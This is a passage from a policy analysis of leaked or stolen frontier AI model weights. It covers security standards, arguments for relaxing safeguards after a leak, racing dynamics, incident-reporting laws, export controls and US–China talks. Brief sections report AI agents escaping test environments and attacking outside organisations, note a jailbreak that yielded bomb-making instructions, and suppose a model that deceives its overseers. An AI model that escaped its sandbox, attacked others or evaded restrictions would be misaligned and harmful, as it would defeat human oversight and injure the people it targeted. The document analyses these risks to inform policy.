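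A national standard would not bind foreign rivals. Chinese companies that publish their weights have nothing to guard after release, so strict rules in the United States would slow American developers but not these companies. If the rules slowed research by a tenth, an American company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would shorten the company's lead by six months, cutting the chance of theft by eight percentage points would save about half a month on average. A government that cared only about the lead might therefore reject the standard. The better argument for it is that a stolen model could harm other people.

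### Help from governments

Rosen wants the US government to give developers specialist advice and classified assessments of the threats they face. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report mainly about Chinese open-weight models, also recommends sharing threat information and strengthening defences. Sharing this information takes developers little time, because a company that knows which of its suppliers interest a foreign agency can concentrate on those and leave the rest of its work unchanged.

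Information does not cover the cost of the measures, though. In the worked example, the company would buy the full set if the government gave it a little over $3.4 billion a year. This would spare other people $16 billion in expected losses, so the subsidy would be good value. But taxpayers may reasonably object to paying rich companies to guard their own property, and a legal requirement would achieve the same result at the companies' expense.

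Governments also struggle to protect themselves. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into the systems of several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Khaleej Times reported that the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had lost many staff to job cuts and had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader. Officials may know a great deal about foreign hackers but have few people to spare to help AI companies. Anything developers told officials about their companies' defences could also leak from the government.

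### Work towards level 5

If strong security were cheaper and less disruptive, companies would adopt more of it without a law requiring it. In the example, the owner would buy the full set of measures once the cost fell below $1.6 billion a year, even if no competitor did the same.

Some of this work has begun. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes and trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computer clusters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had chosen and started two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026. GovAI explains that the projects aim for unprecedented security, but that Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic could therefore postpone the projects under pressure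 from a rival without breaking a promise.

Confidential computing seemed to be the most promising technique in 2024. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, and RAND thought companies could use it for weights in the near future, although it was not yet ready for everyday service. It appeals to a company in a race because it lets the company use the model while keeping the weights protected. Other parts of level 5 will take longer, and some require companies to rethink how they build data centres, which may take years.

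Even perfect protection for weights would leave a company's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how that improve models. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation. A rival that could no longer steal a finished model would have more reason to steal the knowledge of how to train one. It would still have to pay to train its own model, so the theft would save it less time than stealing weights would.

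## Whether "others already have it" justifies fewer precautions

People can cite a leaked model as a reason to be less careful. The owner may say its safeguards no longer matter because others already have the model. A company may say it has to use the leaked copy because its competitors will, and a developer that has lost its lead may say it has to build its next model faster. Nobody has made these arguments about a stolen leading model, because no developer has confirmed such a theft. But companies and officials already make similar arguments about open-weight models and China, and some developers' safety policies let them relax their precautions if rivals have weaker precautions.

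### "Our safeguards no longer matter"

Suppose a chatbot's weights have leaked, and its owner is deciding whether to keep the filters, monitoring and user checks on its own service. The case for dropping them runs like this:

- Anyone who wants to misuse the model can run the leaked copy, which comes without these safeguards.
- The safeguards on the owner's service therefore don't prevent any harm.
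- They cost money and sometimes block honest customers.
- So the owner should drop them.

A leak makes a developer's safeguards pointless only if everyone who would misuse the model can run the leaked copy. The safeguards still stop those who can't.

Whether "others already have it" justifies fewer precautions depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, applies this test to open-weight models by comparing them with closed models, with other technologies such as search engines, and with models whose weights are already public. The agency wanted to avoid stricter rules for open-weight models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that the existence of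 unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Suppose 5,000 hostile groups could misuse the model if the owner offered it to the public without safeguards, and 50 of them can run the leaked copy. Dropping the safeguards would give the model to up to 4,950 more groups, though the true figure would be lower because some would get past the safeguards anyway. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard took a week to get past the restrictions on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 through conversation and obtain bomb-making instructions. If a fifth of the remaining groups could do something similar on the owner's service, dropping the safeguards would still add 3,960 groups.

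| Hostile groups that can run the copy | Groups that dropping the safeguards could add | Change in the number with access |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,950 | 100 times as many |
| 500 | 4,500 | 10 times as many |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | Twice as many |
| 4,900 | 100 | 2% more |

Only in the bottom row, where nearly every group that wants the model already has it, do the safeguards make little difference.

The owner might reply that the 50 groups are the ones that matter, since anyone able to run a large stolen model is probably well organised. Even if each of them were 100 times as likely to cause a disaster as each of the others, dropping the safeguards would almost double the total danger. If each were 1,000 times as likely, dropping them would add about 10%.

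The number of groups that can run a copy depends mostly on the model's size and how far the files have spread. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD ran it on eight of its MI355X AI chips. An organised criminal group could probably rent that many, but a lone amateur might struggle to set them up.

After a public leak, the number of people who can use the model is likely to grow. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can remove a published model's safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Someone could also run the leaked model on a server and sell access. If a government secretly steals the weights, it may remain the only recipient, in which case the owner's safeguards matter almost as much as before.

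### Comparing every model with the last one

Developers who correctly estimate the risk added by each release can still overlook how much the total grows. Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, the company behind the open-weight GLM models, accept that a release adds very little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, and they recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. But they warn that small increases can build up over successive releases. If each of 20 releases raises the total risk by 5%, the risk ends up more than two and a half times as high as at the start.

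According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a developer that justifies each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one is on a "slippery slope". A public leak makes this problem worse, because every developer can then compare its own model with a dangerous one that is already public.

Two companies can also each use the other's lack of safeguards to justify having none. Suppose A and B sell access to equally capable models, and the same 50 of 5,000 groups have leaked copies of both. If A drops its safeguards, all 5,000 groups have access to a model. B can then drop its own without adding any risk, because anyone B turns away can go to A. Each company can now truthfully say that restoring its safeguards alone would make no difference, but if both restored them, the number of groups with access would fall from 5,000 to 50.

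### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

Safeguards sometimes stop people who are trying to prevent harm. This matters more after a leak, because attackers can use the model freely while defenders still have to get past the filters.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when closed models blocked its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

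A wider dispute over open models began the same month. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, even though they mostly offer closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to counter any government move towards a ban.

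The companies' letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers can't control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that defenders still need models comparable to attackers' models to simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that many independent researchers will find more faults than one company would, and that closed models can be breached and so are not inherently safe.

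Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days later. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who want to cause harm. But he doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

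Both sides therefore accept that publishing weights is irreversible, but they disagree about who gains more from it. The answer probably varies by subject, since Hugging Face could investigate an intrusion in hours but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Both sides also have a financial stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing power to people who run open ones.

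The programmer known as antirez objected that open weights are the mildest of the risks from AI. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading AI company, perhaps while it is testing a new model. The attack on Hugging Face gives his view some support, because it began during one of OpenAI's evaluations. If he is right, a leak gives the owner little reason to relax its internal precautions, because the leaked copy doesn't make the next model safer to test.

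### What carries over to a leak

A leak is as irreversible as a release, and defenders need good models at least as much after a leak. But most of the other arguments for open weights apply less well to a leaked model, because nobody chose to publish it.

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 openly because Z.AI had published it. A hospital that used a stolen model to defend its network would risk a lawsuit, and after a secret theft it couldn't obtain the copy. The companies' point about defenders is therefore a reason for the owner to give trusted security staff fuller access to the original model, not to remove the safeguards for everyone.

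A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can also prepare for the release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations (Tse et al.). If weights are stolen instead, attackers may have the model before any defender does.

Developers can prepare even earlier by removing dangerous material from the training data. Users can't recover knowledge the model never had, although they can still supply the material themselves in their prompts. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections. A developer that expects its weights to stay private may instead rely on its filters, which don't come with a stolen copy. A leaked closed model could therefore be more dangerous than an equally capable model that its developer meant to publish.

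Closed models can be breached, as the signatories point out, but that doesn't mean a developer may as well publish. A model with a 10% chance of leaking this year has a 90% chance of staying private, and publishing it would reduce that chance to zero. One advantage of publication over theft is that defenders get the model at the same time as attackers. How much this helps again depends on whether defenders can act quickly enough to use it.

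### "We have to use it because our competitors will"

A company that could download a leaked model might reason as follows:

- Our competitors will use the model without precautions, whatever we do.
- If we don't do the same, we will lose business to them.
- One more user will make little difference to the total harm.
- So we should use it without precautions too.

The weakest part of the argument is usually "whatever we do". In the earlier game with two customers, a firm's best choice could depend on what its competitor did, and real companies also watch each other. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to copy their opponent's last choice. If a country has only four large banks and one announces that it won't use a leaked model, the others may find it easier to abstain, particularly if the first also asks the regulator to check. The announcement wouldn't affect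 criminals or thousands of anonymous people who had downloaded the files.

Restraint prevents harm even when it doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. Suppose 100 companies use the model, and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Together they would cause an average of one accident a year. If one company stops, the average falls to 0.99. That reduction of 0.01 is the same as if the company had been the model's only user and stopped.

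The other 99 users make one company's restraint less valuable only if the disaster can happen just once, because one of them may cause it anyway. There is still a 37% chance that all 99 get through the year without an accident, so the company that stops lowers the chance of disaster by 0.37 percentage points instead of 1.

Competition may give a company a reason to use a leaked model, but it doesn't follow that the company has to take fewer precautions. If checking the model's output delays each job by an hour and no customer would leave over that delay, competition gives the company no reason to skip the check. The company may not need the leaked copy at all if it can buy access to the original model or do the work with a slightly weaker open-weight one.

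Developers face a similar temptation when they decide what to publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They argue that developers should still publish only when they have shown that a release is safe, whatever the commercial pressure, and that the lack of common standards is part of the problem. If one company's restraint fails because it doesn't bind the others, a rule covering every company would address that directly.

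### "We have to build the next model faster"

A developer or government that has lost its lead might make this argument:

- The leak has brought our rival level with us, or nearly so.
- If we take fewer precautions, we will get ahead and stay ahead long enough to benefit.
- Falling behind would be worse than the extra risk of an accident.
- So we should take fewer precautions.

The hardest of these claims to defend after a theft is that the new lead will last. The rival has just shown that it can take a lead away and may be able to do so again. If the owner skips three months of testing to get three months ahead, a second theft could erase that lead in an afternoon.

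Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a broader case of this kind in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, which is one argument for racing to build it. If each model is only a little better than the last, a country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals. A rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's weights, if it were skilled enough to use and improve the copy. A rival that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres, or even bomb them.

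Critics of racing think it makes an accident more likely. Advocates reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay their work too. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the choice with invented payoffs, which they use only to rank the outcomes. The next table shows one country's payoffs, listing first the value they attribute to advocates of racing and then their own.

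| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| **Country races** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

Under the advocates' numbers, the country does better by racing whether or not its rival does. The revised numbers remove the gain from racing alone, because the country's lead may not last.

Even in the revised table, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. If we take their numbers literally, holding back is better only if racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. For example, if the rival has a 40% chance of racing when the country holds back, that chance would have to exceed 60% when the country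 races. If the rival is more than two-thirds likely to race even when the country holds back, the country does better to race.

A theft suggests that the rival is already racing, which favours racing back, but it also lowers the value of getting ahead. If the fear of another theft cut the value of racing alone from 3 to 2.5, the 60% in the example would fall to about 47%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They wrote in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, and they cited research that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. But a year later, Amodei described the large distillation campaigns as the work of companies backed by a state that wants to overtake the United States. People may disagree about racing after a leak because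 they disagree about China's intentions.

### If the rival is a hostile state

Advocates of racing can accept that a lead is fragile and still argue that falling behind a hostile state would be worse than an accident. Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A model that a government secretly stole and restricted in the same way would differ only in who trained it.

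Whether this fear justifies fewer precautions depends on how bad an accident would be and how much the extra speed helps. Suppose that cutting tests raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both countries from 5% to 10%, but also raises the country's chance of winning if there is no disaster from 50% to 60%. The country should then cut the tests unless it considers the disaster more than 2.3 times as bad as its rival's victory. If it expects another theft to halve that 10-point gain, the threshold falls to 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, and anyone who agrees would keep the tests in both cases.

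People can also fear defeat and still want more precautions, as Amodei does. He wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, stop industrial-scale distillation, and make safety tests mandatory. Chip limits could also slow someone who steals model weights.

Abiri questions whether precautions slow developers as much as advocates of deregulation assume, and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is weak evidence about AI, because spending three months testing a finished model will usually delay its release. But some precautions, such as keeping records of what a model does, can run alongside other work and take little time, so even a good reason to hurry doesn't justify dropping them.

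### When each argument succeeds

An owner can reasonably drop a safeguard after a leak if nearly everyone it would stop can already run an equally capable model. This condition is most likely to hold for a small model that has been public for a while. The owner should also check that its case for dropping the safeguard doesn't rely on another company having dropped its own for the same reason.

A company can justify using a leaked model on the grounds that its competitors already have it only if three things are true: its own restraint wouldn't influence them, it would lose a lot by abstaining, and no lawful model would meet its needs. Even then, the argument justifies skipping only those precautions that would themselves make the company lose its business, and only if the harm to other people is small enough to accept.

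Speeding up makes sense if the rival will race regardless, the owner can protect its next model, and losing would be bad enough to outweigh the added danger. A theft by a hostile government with plenty of processors comes closest to meeting these conditions, provided the owner has since fixed its security.

The same leak will rarely justify both dropping public safeguards and speeding up development. If a government secretly steals a leading model, the owner may have reason to hurry, but the thousands of other people who might misuse the model still can't get it. If an old, small model spreads across the internet, its safeguards may soon be pointless, but serious rivals probably already had something as good.

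## What can restore room for caution after a leak

Nobody can recall leaked weights, but the owner and its government can limit what recipients do with them. If that slows the owner's rivals, the owner regains time to test and repair its next model. The right measures depend on who has the copy. When a single rival holds it in secret, the owner has to find out, slow the rival's research and perhaps seek an agreement through its government. When anyone can download the copy, there is no single rival to slow down or bargain with, so preparing for misuse matters more.

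### A theft during a planned pause

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical secret theft of model weights. An American developer has a model that seems to speed up its AI research tenfold. The developer plans to stop development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. American intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal it. While officials and the developer are still discussing what to do, a foreign power takes the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build more powerful systems.

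With a tenfold speed-up, a thief with enough processors could use a three-month pause to do as much research as used to take two and a half years. The developer would find it much harder to go through with its pause, even though its safeguards would be no more ready than before. Wasil and colleagues warn that the foreign power could lose control of what it builds, or keep control and attack other countries. They think the American government would have few options by then, so most of their advice is about preventing the theft. But the scenario also shows what a government would need to have arranged beforehand, and some of these arrangements have changed since 2024.

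### Detecting and confirming the leak

Wasil and colleagues point out that a theft is easier to detect after it has happened, but detecting it then is less useful. They suggest that intelligence agencies look for people planning a theft, for example by intercepting their messages.

Developers may not notice a theft on their own. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April. Neither company reported losing any weights, but a company that misses attacks by its own models could also miss a careful spy stealing its weights.

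An owner also has to avoid reacting to thefts that never happened. Suppose a theft happens once in ten years on average, and the owner's monitoring catches every theft but also raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. The owner would get about 36 false alarms for each theft. If it cut its tests short at every alarm, it would almost always do so needlessly. Before it changes its plans, it needs to know whether any files left its systems, which version of the model they contained and who received them.

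The owner of a leaked model can easily confirm that a public copy is genuine by downloading the files and comparing them with its own. A secret copy is much harder to confirm. If a rival sells access to a suspicious model, the owner can compare the two models' answers, but a model that was only distilled from the original would also give similar answers. If the rival uses the copy only for its own research, the best evidence may come from a spy in its organisation, and a government might not share that evidence with the owner for fear of exposing the spy.

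### Telling governments and other developers

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might not know where to send a warning, and that a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. They recommend a hotline staffed by people who know the subject, written plans that list contacts at AI companies and suppliers of computing power, and regular drills. They also want auditors inside the companies, who would know what a model could do before anyone stole it. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems.

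When Wasil and colleagues wrote, a presidential order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government how they protected their weights and who held them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws on reporting incidents, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table shows what each requires when someone takes a model's weights.

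| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Taking the weights "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| **New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027** | The same | 72 hours after the developer establishes that there was an incident, or has good reason to believe it | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
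| **EU code of practice, July 2025 version** | Taking the weights is itself a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office |

The California wording comes from the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). For New York, the law firm Wiley quotes the same condition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains the 72-hour deadline.

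In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, neither American law would require the developer to report the theft on discovering it, because nobody has been hurt yet. Once someone is hurt, the developer may be unable to tell that its model was involved. Read literally, SB 53's 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury doesn't help either, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights doesn't count as one until it has injured someone.

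An earlier version of New York's law was broader, covering theft and accidental release of weights, according to National Law Review. It required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and the theft of a dangerous model would probably have provided that evidence. In March 2026 the state adopted a final version closer to California's. The EU code suits a secret theft better because it doesn't require injury, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

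None of these rules ensures that other developers hear about a theft. California keeps the reports out of its public records, although it may pass them to the federal government. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymous. An intruder who succeeds at one company will probably try the same method at another, so a private warning on the first day could help more than a formal report two weeks later. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes an industry centre for sharing such warnings and a single federal agency to support developers. It also warns that officials may not learn that a powerful internal model exists until someone has stolen it.

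The owner may hesitate to warn its competitors, because the warning would reveal that it had lost part of its lead. A centre that shared the intruder's methods without naming the victim would partly solve this. After a public leak, competitors already know about the loss, and the most helpful information the owner can share is what the model can do.

### Legal action and takedowns

Courts are slow compared with the competition between AI developers. An owner that sues a rival company might win damages after three years, which would be too late to give it the extra months it needs for testing now. An early court order to stop using the copy would be more useful, but the owner would first have to prove that the rival had the weights, and the order would not stop a foreign government.

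Prosecutors can at least charge the insider. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets, as The Cipher Brief notes. In the stolen-weights scenario, an arrest would not slow the foreign power, but the developer might learn from it which files were taken and how, and so be able to protect the next model.

After a public leak, takedown requests can keep a model off popular websites and make it harder for businesses to sell access to it, though they can't remove copies that people share directly with each other, as Meta found with LLaMA. Takedown requests matter most for very large models, because few people can run one at home and the rest need a hosted service. A service that wants thousands of customers has to be easy to find, which also makes it easy for the model owner's lawyers to find.

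### Denying computing power to recipients

A rival with a stolen research model still needs processors to run it, so limiting the rival's supply is the most direct way to give the owner back some time. The United States already restricts the chips China can buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also acted to stop them from using better American chips in data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company involved has its headquarters in the United States. No leak prompted the rule, but a government might tighten such a measure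 after one.

In the earlier example, developer Y has a stolen copy and half of developer X's computing power, and X is eight months ahead. If chip limits kept Y to a third of X's computing power, each of Y's two steps would take 12 months instead of eight, and X's lead would double to 16 months. That is probably too optimistic, because recent Chinese progress suggests that each fourfold shortage of computing power adds only about six and a half months. At that rate, the same limits would add about two months to X's lead, which might still be enough to finish a set of tests.

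Chip limits also work slowly, because they affect only future deliveries and the rival keeps the processors it already has. China is also trying to replace American chips with its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s for this reason, though he thought China was probably many years behind. These limits would barely affect a thief that needs only a few thousand answers.

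If the copy is public, export rules are too blunt. Companies that rent out processors could instead search for the leaked files and refuse to run them. A customer could evade a check for exact copies by training the model a little further, which changes the weights, or by encrypting the files so the company can't read them. The checks would still catch careless users and put little burden on honest customers.

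### Preparing defences against misuse

The owner of a leaked model knows better than most recipients what the model can do, so it can tell likely victims where to expect attacks. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Z.AI had warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. After a leak, the owner would have to give similar warnings while attackers were already using the model.

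Some defences take too long to put in place if work starts only after a leak. When the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption, leading American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to adopt more advanced encryption immediately. Replacing encryption across banks and governments takes years. It also protects only what people send afterwards, so a spy who has recorded old messages could still use a stolen model to read them. Replacement should therefore begin when a developer discovers that its model can break encryption, even if the weights seem safe.

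If the theft is still secret and the government tells thousands of hospitals and power companies to prepare for a particular kind of attack, the thief will probably learn that someone has noticed. The government could ask for the same repairs without giving the reason, but organisations that don't know how urgent the danger is may delay them.

Good defences also give the owner one less reason to hurry. If software companies have already fixed the faults that the leaked model can find, the owner doesn't have to release a better model early to help them. But a rival that uses the leaked model for research will still be catching up with the owner.

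### Negotiating restraint

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It says some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, after which models could improve too quickly for people to oversee. A company or country that slows down alone risks being overtaken, so the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate, shared slowdown. These tools would have to include ways for each side to check that the others were complying. Several industry leaders have since said they are open to the idea, but no binding agreement has followed.

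American legislators have proposed ways to stop a dangerous model at home. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Neither would stop a copy on a foreign thief's computers. Suspending the owner's work after a theft might protect people from the owner's model but let the thief move ahead.

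#### Why a leak makes agreement harder

A public leak can increase the number of parties that must cooperate for an agreement to work. If each party has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do, two parties would both keep it 81% of the time, but ten would all keep it only 35% of the time. Most people who download a model could not build a better one, so they wouldn't need to join an agreement about research, but a few new companies or governments with large data centres might need to.

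Checking how people use a model is also harder than checking whether they are training one. A large training run occupies many thousands of processors for months, and inspectors could look for that. A company that uses a stolen model to design experiments may run it on the same machines it uses to answer customers' questions, and the two activities look much alike from outside the building.

Agreements that limit training have a further weakness after a theft, because the thief already has a trained model. A country that broke the agreement could start using its stolen copy the same day, instead of spending months training a model while the others might notice in time to respond. The others also could not rely on a promise to delete the weights.

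#### Where a leak may help

A theft can also give the owner's country a reason to negotiate. A country that is far ahead may refuse a deal because it expects to win anyway, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Once its rival has the same AI model, it has less to give up by making a deal.

Both sides could also test the model they were discussing. If the owner warns that its model deceives the people overseeing it, a rival with the weights can repeat the tests, while one without them may suspect a trick. This would matter in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, where the developer wanted to pause because it lacked adequate safeguards, a problem the thief now shares. The thief might still think it could solve the problem faster than the owner, or might never run the tests.

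A public leak gives rival governments a common interest, because criminals with a capable model are a danger to all of them. Ding and Anderson describe Chinese companies acting on a similar concern. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot made their recent models less able to attack computer networks, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. China's commerce ministry drafted a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. In October the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

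These steps show that Chinese companies and officials take some of the same dangers seriously, even without a treaty. They are weaker evidence that China would slow its own research. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset, and a government can keep such an asset at home while still improving it.

#### The talks between the United States and China

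In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

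Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks. The published accounts mention no limit on how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

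The incident channel is still an improvement on 2024, when Wasil and colleagues could only recommend creating one. If China were the thief in their scenario, the United States could use the channel to explain why the developer had wanted to pause. But China would have to admit to the theft before it could discuss what to do with the model, and the United States might not want to reveal how much it knew. The channel would be easier to use if criminals had the copy, since neither government would be accusing the other.

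Tighter chip limits could help or hurt bargaining. If China stole the weights, tighter limits would slow it down and might give it a reason to negotiate, because the United States could offer to relax them. But they could also convince China that the United States wanted to stay ahead permanently, and a promise to slow down would then look like a trap. An offer to relax particular limits in return for inspections would at least give China something it could check.

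### Threatening sabotage

A country could try to deter a rival from racing by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers already have this option, because each could use cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres to disrupt another's attempt to dominate through AI.

The threat of attacking data centres is weaker once a model's weights have been copied. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and an attack partway through could set the developer back by months. A thief with a finished model has no training run to interrupt. The thief can store spare copies in several cities and, if an attack disables one group of processors, run the model on another. The threat keeps some force because the thief may still need a large data centre to build a much better model. But a country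 that attacked one to gain a few months for safety tests would risk a war.
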